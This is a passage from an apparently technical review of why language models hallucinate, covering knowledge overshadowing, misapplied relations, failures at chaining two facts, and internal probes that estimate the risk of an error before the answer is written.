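4. Add up the negative values, then add a reward for tokens that are plausible only when the word is present. A positive total marks the word as overshadowed. If the total is not positive, try the next word.
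5. Once a word has been found, rank the plausible tokens by the difference from step 3 instead of by their probability, and choose the highest. Tokens that are plausible only with the word present get a similar score.

Suppose, with invented numbers and each name treated as one token, that the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | With "singer" | Without "singer" | Difference in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
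| Kim Jong Un | 0.60 | 0.90 | −0.41 |
| Hyon Song-wol | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

Ordinary decoding picks Kim Jong Un, but the ranking in step 5 puts Hyon Song-wol first because the word "singer" made her name ten times as likely. The ranking measures how much the word raises a name's probability, not whether the name is correct, so a South Korean singer whose probability rose from 0.01 to 0.12 would have ranked first instead.

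Zhang and colleagues tested CoDA on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, two models from 2023. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the expected one:

| Test | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CoDA | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs with a changed ending | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Documents with a swapped answer | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Times of invented events | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
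| Random tokens | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

These are large gains, and CoDA also beat the other methods it was compared with, including step-by-step reasoning and asking the model to review its own answers. But the tests mostly measure whether a model follows its prompt. For the test in the second row, the researchers replaced the true answer in a document with a random one, and the model scored a point for repeating the replacement. A method that makes models rely more on the prompt will do well on such tests, but it will do badly when the prompt is wrong.

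CoDA made little difference to Llama 2's accuracy on ordinary factual questions. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 56.3% on TriviaQA and from 22.1% to 24.3% on Natural Questions, and it fell slightly on two of three other tests. Either overshadowing causes few of the errors on such questions, or CoDA cannot correct the errors that overshadowing causes.

The approach also helps least where hallucination is most frequent. With an earlier version of the method, Zhang and colleagues reduced Llama 2's hallucination rate on random tokens from 56.3% to 38.5% at P = 10, but only from 96.1% to 82.6% at P = 100. The method has little to amplify if the model has hardly learned the rare answer. Simply repeating the neglected condition in the prompt did not help on questions about celebrities, where Llama 2's rate went from 82.7% to 83.3%.

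Huang and colleagues tried to correct the error inside the model. They found that some attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens the model uses, focus on the distinguishing word, and that more of them do so as the model recovers. They then removed connections that contributed little to telling the rare prompt from the common one. In one example, the probability of the wrong answer fell from 92% to 2%, and the probability of the right one rose from 7% to 51%. Because they chose the number of connections separately for each prompt, the result is more useful as evidence for their account of the mechanism than as a practical remedy.

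Two papers from 2026 explore related ideas, but neither replicates the log-linear law. A method also called *CoDA* (2026) strengthens the signals that attention heads carry from retrieved documents, so that the model relies on the documents more than on its memory. Like the other CoDA, it aims to make a model use its prompt, but it does not mask words. *Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?* (Fang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explores contrastive decoding for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token.

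## Combining a relation with the wrong entity

In knowledge overshadowing, a model neglects a word that should affect its answer. Irrelevant words can also change the answer. Asked to continue "The original language of A Secret was", Llama 3 8B correctly answers "French". With "Honda Civic, produced by Honda" in front of the same words, it answers "Japanese". The added words don't mention Japan and have nothing to do with the film. The model still answers with a language, as the question requires, but gives the language of Honda's home country instead of the film's.

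*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls this class-based misgeneralisation. According to the paper, the model derives the class of the answer and combines it with a feature of some entity in the prompt. Here, the model combines "language" with "Japan" to get "Japanese", applying the right relation to an entity from the wrong sentence.

### Answers that follow an unrelated statement

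Cheng and colleagues took about 27,600 questions covering 39 relations. In front of each question they put, one at a time, about 3,900 statements drawn from the same 39 relations, which made 106 million prompts. They then compared each model's likeliest answer with and without the added statement:

| Model | Correct, question alone | Correct, with statement | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
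| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 57.1% |

Most of the effect does not show up in accuracy. For Llama, 11.5% of all answers went from right to wrong and 7.4% from wrong to right, changes that partly cancel out. Another 19.4% went from one wrong answer to another, which does not affect accuracy.

To test whether the changes fit their account, the team examined 500 candidates that the added statement had moved from outside the model's top ten answers into its top three. Of these, 81.6% reflected an identifiable feature of the statement, 84.4% belonged to the class that the question called for, and 71.0% did both. A candidate in the top three is not always the answer the model gives, so the 71.0% is not a share of false answers. Some cases are also simpler than the Honda case. After "The mother tongue of Dominique Sanda is French", a model may say that the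 original language of Puss in Boots was French, which only requires copying "French" from the statement.

Changing the added statement while keeping the question the same gives clearer evidence. On its own, the question about the original language of A Hunting Accident gets the answer "English". After a statement about the composer Amilcare Ponchielli the answer is "Italian", and after one about the Toyota Alphard it is "Japanese". (The film is in Russian, so all three are false.)

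These errors fit the definition of overgeneralisation. Neighbouring sentences in ordinary text are usually about related things, so a text that has just mentioned a Japanese car maker is more likely than most to mention a Japanese film next. The experimenters removed this pattern by pairing statements and questions at random.

The test probably exaggerates how often such errors occur in normal use, because it used base models, which are not trained as assistants, and allowed only answers that begin with a capital letter. A larger model did not help much, though. A candidate brought in by the statement came first in about a quarter of the prompts for both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which date from 2024.

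### Two routes to the answer

To see how the answer forms inside the model, Cheng and colleagues also took the hidden state at the last word of the prompt after each layer and converted it to logits, as if that layer were the final one. In one example with the statement about Honda, the top word in Llama 3 8B was mostly "languages" from layer 16 to layer 19, then "English", and became "Japanese" only at the end. Averaged over many prompts, words for the class led in the lower layers, and specific answers began to rise around the middle. The class words behaved the same way without the added statement, so the statement seems to affect which language the model outputs, not whether it outputs a language. However, the question contains the word "language", so a high score for "languages" may partly come from the wording of the prompt.

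To trace the source of the entity, the team added random noise to the names in the prompt, then restored the original hidden states one at a time and measured how much each one brought back the original candidates. They found two routes. The model starts to process information about the film at around layer 8, while information about Honda reaches the last word from layer 17. Both routes are active whichever answer the model gives, and the stronger one determines that answer.

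To test this, the team stopped the last word from attending to the added statement at layers 17 and 24, using 1,000 prompts where the model had answered with a candidate from the statement. In 465 of them, the answer switched to one the model had already considered plausible for the question alone, and in 407 it still came from the statement. The average probability of the statement's candidate fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when the team blocked two random layers. So attention to the irrelevant statement causes many of these answers. The new answer is not necessarily correct, since a switch to "English" for the Russian film would also count.

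### Questions that chain two facts

Some questions involve a second entity without naming it. To complete "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", a model needs to know that his mother was Maria Anna and that her husband was Leopold. Maria Anna is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the subject of the second. (The fine-tuning tests on cities and countries have the same structure, with the city as the bridge.)

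Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, tested Llama 2 7B on 568 chains of this kind, in which all three entities are people. They compared how the model ranked three possible answers:

| Answer in the Mozart example | What the model has done | Share of chains |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold | Applied both relations correctly | 52.3% |
| Maria Anna | Stopped at the bridge | 42.4% |
| Constanze | Named the spouse of Mozart himself | 5.3% |

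A model that answers "Maria Anna" has not applied the second relation to anyone, while one that answers "Constanze" has applied it to the wrong person. Only the second error is an overgeneralisation, because the model reaches a false answer by applying the relation it has learned between people and their spouses. Answers like this make up about one in nine of the errors in the table. The answer alone does not show whether the model picked the wrong person or ignored the word "mother's". If it ignored the word, the error would be a case of overshadowing.

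Yu and colleagues explain why the model so often answers with the bridge entity. The model reads from left to right, so its hidden states at "mother's" are the same whether or not "spouse" follows. In the late layers, these states already favour "Maria". In the chains that fail, the last word picks up this information at around layer 28 of 32. The remaining layers raise the score of "Leopold" a little, but they raise the score of "Maria" more.

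Newer small models make the same mistake. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, wrote 20 chains and tested three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models knew nearly all the single facts, but each answered only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions correctly. When they were wrong, they typically gave the bridge, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

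Yavuz could also produce this error on purpose. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered "Scar" to a two-step question that goes from The Lion King to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz then replaced the values of 12 neurons (single numbers inside the model) with their values from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and the answer became "Simba". Across the three models, this replacement made the answer begin with the bridge (the middle entity, here Simba) in 26 of 32 chains, while changing 12 random neurons never did. Values from an unrelated chain also weakened the right answer, so part of the effect is general disruption.

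### When the bridge is out of date

A model can also apply the second relation to a bridge entity that is no longer correct. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that a woman is now a citizen of Japan. The model answers "Japan" when asked for her citizenship, but when asked for her country's head of state, it may name the head of state of her former country.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested such cases in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 213 questions in which the new fact is the first step. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact almost perfectly but answered only 30% of the combined questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% of the same chains correctly with the original facts. Depending on the model and the training method, 25% to 56% of the wrong answers were the bridge itself, here "Japan".

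Shi examined Qwen 2.5 7B's hidden state at the words that describe the bridge, such as "the country she is a citizen of". At the layer where the model finishes using the bridge, this state was closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of the questions. Shi then replaced it with the state the model computes for the new entity's name in a neutral sentence. Accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions had been between 21% and 28%, depending on how the new facts had been taught, and rose to about 54% with the replacement.

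The reverse also worked. Shi developed a training method that pulls the bridge's hidden state towards that of the new entity. In models trained this way, putting the old entity back reduced accuracy from just over 50% to between 12% and 31%. The model can therefore carry out the second step, and this is good causal evidence that the chain goes wrong at the entity. The fall in accuracy does not show what the new answers were, so confirming an overgeneralisation would also require checking that they name the old country's head of state.

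Shi's method raised accuracy on the 213 questions to between 62% and 71%, higher than the models had achieved with their original knowledge. The method used no training examples that chain two facts.

### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Large models also fail to combine facts they have learned. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Bridge Routing Heads*, collected questions that combine two facts, both of which Llama 3.1 70B had learned. They removed questions the model could still answer without the starting entity or the first relation. The model answered only 3,538 of the remaining 10,059 English questions correctly (35%). They also identified attention heads that carry the bridge, the entity linking the two facts, to the final answer. Strengthening the output of these heads corrected up to 51.7% of the questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language,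 so the model must have already learned the facts needed for those questions.

How the model learned the facts also matters. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the individual facts, and the training data included 450 other chains with their answers. But when asked directly for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the models did no better than chance.

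Balesni and colleagues tried to help Llama 3 8B chain two facts by making it store the first in earlier layers than the second, as chaining requires, but accuracy stayed near chance. The models succeeded when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when they had learned one of the two in pretraining. The pretraining result agrees with Feng and colleagues' experiment on people's cities and languages.

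Two experiments with small models trained from scratch suggest that a model can combine a fact with another in a new question only if the fact appeared in such combinations during training. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained GPT-2 models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly but about 1% of those that combine two facts. When the team added combined facts about some of the people to the training text, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, while accuracy for everyone else stayed at 1% to 2%.

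*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about abstract symbols. The model could chain two facts only if the second had already been used as a second step in training, though the first did not need to have been part of a chain. This is because when the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on, so training on single facts does not teach the upper layers to look up a fact about an entity that the lower layers have just found.

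Running the model through the same layers twice largely solved this problem, because the second pass can look up the next fact in the same layers where the first pass looked up the bridge. Yu and colleagues proposed a similar remedy called "back attention", which makes information from late layers available to earlier ones. It improved the performance of four language models on five reasoning datasets.

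### Right answers that bypass the bridge

A correct answer does not prove that a model used the bridge. One test question in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model could take a shortcut and answer from the association between her and her country, without working out the year.

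The shortcut causes an overgeneralisation error when the associated country is the wrong answer. Emma Stone is also American, but she was born in 1988, when the Games were in Seoul. A model that answered "the United States" because she is American would be wrong, since her nationality doesn't determine which country hosted the Games that year. As with Tokyo and the largest-city rule, a correct answer about Johansson doesn't reveal whether the model used the shortcut.

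Yang and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models' success rate at combining facts they knew was 80% when the intermediate step was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. The contrast would make sense if training text uses countries as intermediate steps more often than years, though the figures alone don't establish this.

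Hidden states also suggest that models don't always work through a chain in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the earliest layer at which they could read each entity in a chain from the model's hidden states. For chains of four facts in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge was readable at the name of the starting entity only from layer 5.6. This did not happen with chains of two facts. The order is hard to reconcile with a strict step-by-step process, although readings from such early layers are noisy and the model may not use an answer at the point where it can be read.

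The shortcut is fully visible in a very simple model. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) trained models on the single facts of each chain but on no chained questions. The models failed to combine the facts until the training data also included examples that only required repeating the name of the bridge. Even a one-layer model then succeeded, although it had no second layer for a second step. It had formed a direct link from the starting entity to the final answer, through the same bias towards a small nuclear norm that linked Raul to Java in Huang and colleagues' analysis.

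Direct links work less well when one starting entity leads to several bridges. Accuracy fell in both the simple model and full transformers as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. If Alice has a friend and an enemy, direct links connect her to both their birthplaces. The simple model only adds up separate scores for "Alice", "enemy" and "birthplace", so its table doesn't record which birthplace belongs to whom. It would probably sometimes give the friend's birthplace when asked for the enemy's, applying the right relation to the wrong entity.

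### Writing out the steps

If a model writes "Russ is married to Hay" before it answers, the bridge entity, Hay, becomes part of the text. The second step is then an ordinary question about Hay, which the model can process from its first layer on. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuned models that did no better than chance when answering directly mostly answered correctly when they wrote out the steps. The frontier models tested on real-world facts also did better with written steps, although this advantage may be shrinking as models grow.

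Written steps should be especially effective against stopping at the bridge, because the model can name the bridge and then continue. They are less certain to prevent the second kind of error. A model that writes down the wrong person will probably then answer correctly about that person, but a reader can at least see where the chain went wrong. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether written steps would also protect a model from the sentence about Honda, since they had their models answer immediately.

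Reasoning models, which write out their steps by default, still make mistakes on chained questions. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) compared the steps these models wrote with the steps each question required. In Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, fully correct reasoning became rarer as questions needed more steps, and unnecessary steps became more common on harder questions. On questions that compare two chains, 94% to 100% of the models' reasoning was fully correct. Claude sometimes skipped a step and still reached the right answer, so a model's written steps are not always a complete record of how it reached its answer.

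Models can also confuse entities when the text they are given contains the facts. In one case from *NovelHopQA* (2025), a test of questions about long stories, a model had to follow a group of knights through four events and say who secured a bridge. It answered "Sir Percival" instead of "Sir Galahad". Sir Percival is also a knight in the story, so checking only the answer's type would not catch the error.

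The strongest models of late 2026 depend less on written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that chain four or five facts without writing out any steps, though it is less reliable when one of the facts is obscure. Older models' low scores on two-fact questions are therefore a poor guide to current models' abilities. But when a model answers directly, readers can't see which bridge entity it used, so a wrong one is harder to spot.

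## Detecting the risk before the answer is written

Even if a wrong step stays hidden, a developer can try to estimate the risk of an error in advance. "In advance" can mean before fine-tuning, before anyone asks a question, or after the model has read a question but before it writes the first word of its answer. Different predictors are available at each time:

| Time | Predictor | What it needs | What it can flag |
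|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Precision of the map W from one set of answers to another | The model's logits | Pairs of facts where a new fact may lead to a false one |
| Before fine-tuning | Ratio of common to rare statements, as in the log-linear law | Counts from the training data | Rare conditions that a common pattern may override |
| Before a question | Linearity of a relation | Hidden states and a list of true facts | Relations for which the model readily makes up answers |
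| Before a question | Probe on an entity's name | Hidden states, and test results for other entities | Entities that the model knows little about |
| After the question, before the answer | Probe on the question | Hidden states, and test results for other questions | Single questions that the model will probably get wrong |

Predictions made earlier are less specific, and only a probe on the question scores each question separately. Most of these methods also need access to the model's internals, so people who use a closed model through a company's website can't apply them.

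### Familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They asked about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. At the last token of each name, they calculated

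separation = share of known names where the direction is active − share of unknown names where it is active

The best directions were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. One is active for Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the team added them to the hidden states of the chat version while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities. The smaller model refused some questions without this change. Adding the "unknown" direction made it refuse nearly all of them, while adding the "known" direction made refusals slightly rarer. In one case, the "known" direction led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

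The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so this test shows what effect the directions can have but doesn't measure their normal effect. A second test gives better evidence of their normal role. When the team changed the smaller model's weights so that no layer could write to the "unknown" direction, the model refused much less often.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, so chat training seems to have connected refusal to a familiarity signal that already existed.

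### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), published in its Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said that it could find no record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The researchers traced the difference to groups of features, which are directions like those in Gemma:

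1. The chat format activates "can't answer" features whatever the question is, so refusal is the default.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and Claude answers "Basketball".

When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, and in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features for Jordan, Claude sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude refuse to answer about Jordan. Most interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude they have found only part of the mechanism.

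The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed these features, Claude eventually refused. So the familiar name had turned off the refusal, and Claude then gave a paper that fitted his field.

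This explains why Claude answered, but not why it chose that paper. The answer would be an overgeneralisation if Claude had learned that prominent researchers wrote the prominent papers in their field and applied that pattern here. If so, replacing Karpathy with a well-known economist in the question should lead Claude to name a well-known economics paper.

### Recognising someone without knowing the facts

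How far can familiarity and knowledge diverge? Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both in Bielik, a family of Polish models. The test asked who a person was, using 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. A linear probe read the hidden state at the end of the question. The lenient count below requires five sampled answers that all get the main facts right, and the strict count requires five without any error:

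| Parameters | AUROC, famous or invented | Famous athletes answered correctly, strict | Same, lenient | AUROC, right or wrong among famous athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.99 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 | 0.68 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.00 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 | 0.76 |
| 7 billion | 0.99 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 | 0.71 |
| 11 billion | 1.00 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 | 0.93 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous names almost perfectly. The probe did equally well on famous and obscure real athletes, so the odd sound of invented names can't explain the result. But the smallest model often made up achievements for people it recognised.

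The last column, which uses the lenient count, is much less reliable than the second. Each value is the best over all layers, and picking the best layer can produce an AUROC above 0.7 even with shuffled labels. Only the 0.93 is clearly higher, and it depends on nine athletes whom the model got wrong. Brzezinka treats it as suggestive.

The models hardly used the familiarity signal. They gave 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and refused only twice. A probe can therefore detect that a name is unfamiliar even when the model goes on to answer as if it were familiar.

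### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

A developer may want to know which entities a model is weak on before any user asks about them. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, built a probe for this called KEEN. They give the model a neutral sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon" and take the hidden state at the last token of the name, averaged over three layers about three quarters of the way through the model. From this vector z, the probe computes

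estimated share of correct answers = σ(θ · z)

Here θ is a list of trained weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The training target is the share of questions about the entity that the model answers correctly, with about five questions for each entity.

In six models with up to 13 billion parameters, KEEN's estimate had a correlation of 0.58 to 0.68 with the actual share of questions about new entities that the model answered correctly. The number of visits to an entity's Wikipedia page had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.32. A correlation of 0.64 still leaves about 60% of the variation unexplained. KEEN also can't identify which fact a model is missing. It might estimate that a model answers 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but it can't predict that the model will get his military academy wrong.

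KEEN can also miss a drop in accuracy after fine-tuning. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text about one person or thing at a time and checked its answers about others. For 85 entities chosen because KEEN had missed a decline, accuracy fell from 50% to 24%, while the average KEEN score rose from 0.46 to 0.49. The model still held the facts, since accuracy returned almost to its old level when the team passed the hidden states of the name directly to the second-last layer, skipping most of the later ones. This agrees with Dang and colleagues' finding that a fine-tuned model can keep old facts but lose the ability to retrieve them. KEEN measures what the hidden state contains, so it misses errors that arise when later layers fail to use that information.

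### Probes that read the question

A probe on the whole question can take the requested fact into account. In an early study, *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicted hallucination with an average accuracy of 84% across 15 kinds of task. Accuracy is hard to compare between studies, because a detector that never gives a warning is also 84% accurate if 16% of the answers are wrong. Later work mostly reports AUROC.

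Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the hidden state h at the last token of each question and averaged it separately over the questions the model got right and those it got wrong. With μ_right and μ_wrong for the two averages and μ for their midpoint, the score of a new question is

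score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A high score means that the question resembles those the model answered correctly. The best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model. The team trained the probe only on trivia questions, then tested it on other subjects. They compared it with a classifier that sees only the text of the question, as represented by a separate model, and with the confidence that the model states when asked. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models:

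| Test questions | Probe | Text of the question | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Country of a city | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth year of a notable person | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Winner of an Olympic event | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the probe on trivia in five of the six models, so the wording of the questions was enough to pick out many of the hard ones. But the probe did better on cities in every model, so it had learned something from trivia about the model's own knowledge that also applies to other facts. This doesn't extend to maths, where the scores are close to chance.

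Training the probe on about 2,560 labelled questions worked as well as training it on the full set of more than 48,000. When a model said "I don't know", the probe's score was usually at the low end, so the direction seems to reflect confidence as well as correctness. Confidence can be misplaced, though, and one of the highest-scoring wrong answers said that A. A. Milne, the author of *Winnie-the-Pooh*, was born in 1892 instead of 1882.

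### From one answer to a chance of error

Most probes learn from a single answer to each question, labelled right or wrong. But models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get both right and wrong answers. If the right answer is the most likely one but has a probability of only 0.4, the usual label would be "correct", even though the model would be wrong in 60% of randomly drawn answers.

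In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) therefore train their probe to predict the share of ten randomly sampled answers that are wrong. On average, this share equals the true chance of error, but it can be well off for a single question. If the true chance is 0.6, the standard error with ten samples is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10), or about 0.15.

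They also let the probe choose which words of the question to use. A trained vector q gives each token j a weight, and the probe reads the weighted average of the hidden states:

weight_j = exp(q · h_j) / Σ_k exp(q · h_k)

risk = σ(w · Σ_j weight_j h_j + b)

These are the AUROCs on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The last two columns use the new probe, trained on shares of wrong answers:

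| Model | Length of the question | Model's own estimate | Linear probe, before the answer | New probe, before the answer | New probe, after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

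Most of the gain over the linear probe comes from weighting the words. Training on ten sampled answers instead of one adds only 0.01 to 0.04. The linear probe is also a weak baseline, because it averages the last layer over all the words, while intermediate layers were often the most informative. Miftakhova and Zaytsev trained a separate probe for each dataset, so their scores don't show how well a probe would work on a new dataset.

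*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, which the model processes like extra words. The vectors are trained together with a linear probe while the model's weights stay fixed. They can make information about a coming error easier to read from the hidden state. But they also change every later hidden state, so a developer would normally have to run the question through the model twice, once with the vectors to get the risk score and once without them to get the answer.

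Mrykhin and Malykh tested three sizes of Qwen 3 on trivia, school maths and medical exam questions. In eight of the nine combinations, PEP did better before the answer was written than an ordinary linear probe did afterwards. But this advantage did not extend to new kinds of questions. With Gemma 3 12B, they trained PEP on two of the datasets and tested it on the third. It scored 0.63 on trivia, 0.53 on medicine and 0.52 on maths. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got better transfer from trivia to questions about cities, probably because both require recalling a fact. A developer should test a probe on the kinds of questions users will ask.

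### Is it better to wait for the answer?

A probe applied after the answer can use the answer as well as the question, and this usually helps. On SQuAD, a set of short reading questions, Miftakhova and Zaytsev's best method after the answer beat their best one before it in all five models, by 0.01 to 0.11. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, trained the same linear probe at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the answer, on models that had to answer from a supplied text. Singh trained the probes on English or Hindi and tested them on a mixture of the two. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.95 before the answer and 0.92 to 0.99 after it, improving in all six comparisons. The high scores are partly doubtful because one of the three models answered correctly less than 1% of the time in the mixed language, so its results depend on about twenty correct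 answers.

Waiting to probe should matter more when the model reasons at length, because much of what determines the answer then happens after the question. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this on maths with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort. Between low and high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the AUROC of a linear probe on the question fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information remained but couldn't be extracted linearly.

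A probe at any position should be compared with simpler methods. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) had models write conclusions from a set of premises. Before the answer, a baseline with four simple features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new data better than any probe of the hidden states. After the answer, a baseline that used the length, format and completeness of the text also beat the probes, because the models often failed by writing visible fragments. A false answer of the right kind, such as "Toronto", has no such fault, so surface features should help less with overgeneralisation errors.

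### Refusing, looking the fact up, and false alarms

A developer can use a risk score to make the model refuse, have it look the fact up, or pass the question to a stronger model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used risk scores to pass questions to stronger models, and on one set of maths problems they matched the accuracy of their best model at up to 70% lower cost.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. A probe with an AUROC of about 0.8 might catch 70% of the errors while also flagging 25% of the correct answers. (The exact trade-off depends on how the scores are distributed and where the developer sets the threshold.) It then flags 140 errors and 200 correct answers, so most of its warnings are false alarms. The table compares what the developer could do next, assuming that looking a fact up gives the right answer 95% of the time:

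| Response | Right | Wrong | Refused | Facts looked up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 800 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse the flagged questions | 600 | 60 | 340 | 0 |
| Look up the flagged questions | 923 | 77 | 0 | 340 |
| Look up every question | 950 | 50 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the model refuses, the user loses 200 correct answers to false alarms and avoids 140 errors. This is worthwhile only if an error does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a correct answer does good, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 0.59 in the scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues. Refusing would make the model worse for a casual quiz but probably better for questions about drug doses.

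If the model looks the fact up, a false alarm adds only a search, some delay and a small risk that the source is wrong. Here, doing about a third as many searches gives most of the benefit of searching every time.

False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If the model got only 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, the same probe would flag 35 errors and about 238 correct answers, nearly seven false alarms for each error caught. Refusing to answer the flagged questions would then be hard to justify for most purposes, but looking up the facts could still be worthwhile.

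The calculation treats all errors alike. If most of the errors the probe misses follow strong associations, using the probe will remove many arbitrary guesses but leave overgeneralisation errors in place.

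## Why detectors miss errors that follow strong associations

There is a general argument for expecting detectors to catch arbitrary guesses but miss overgeneralisation errors:

1. Detectors mainly measure whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge.
2. Overgeneralisation errors draw on stored knowledge too.
3. Detectors therefore tend to mistake these errors for correct answers.

The word "mainly" allows exceptions. If hidden states also contain some information about whether an answer is true, a probe could still detect some of these errors.

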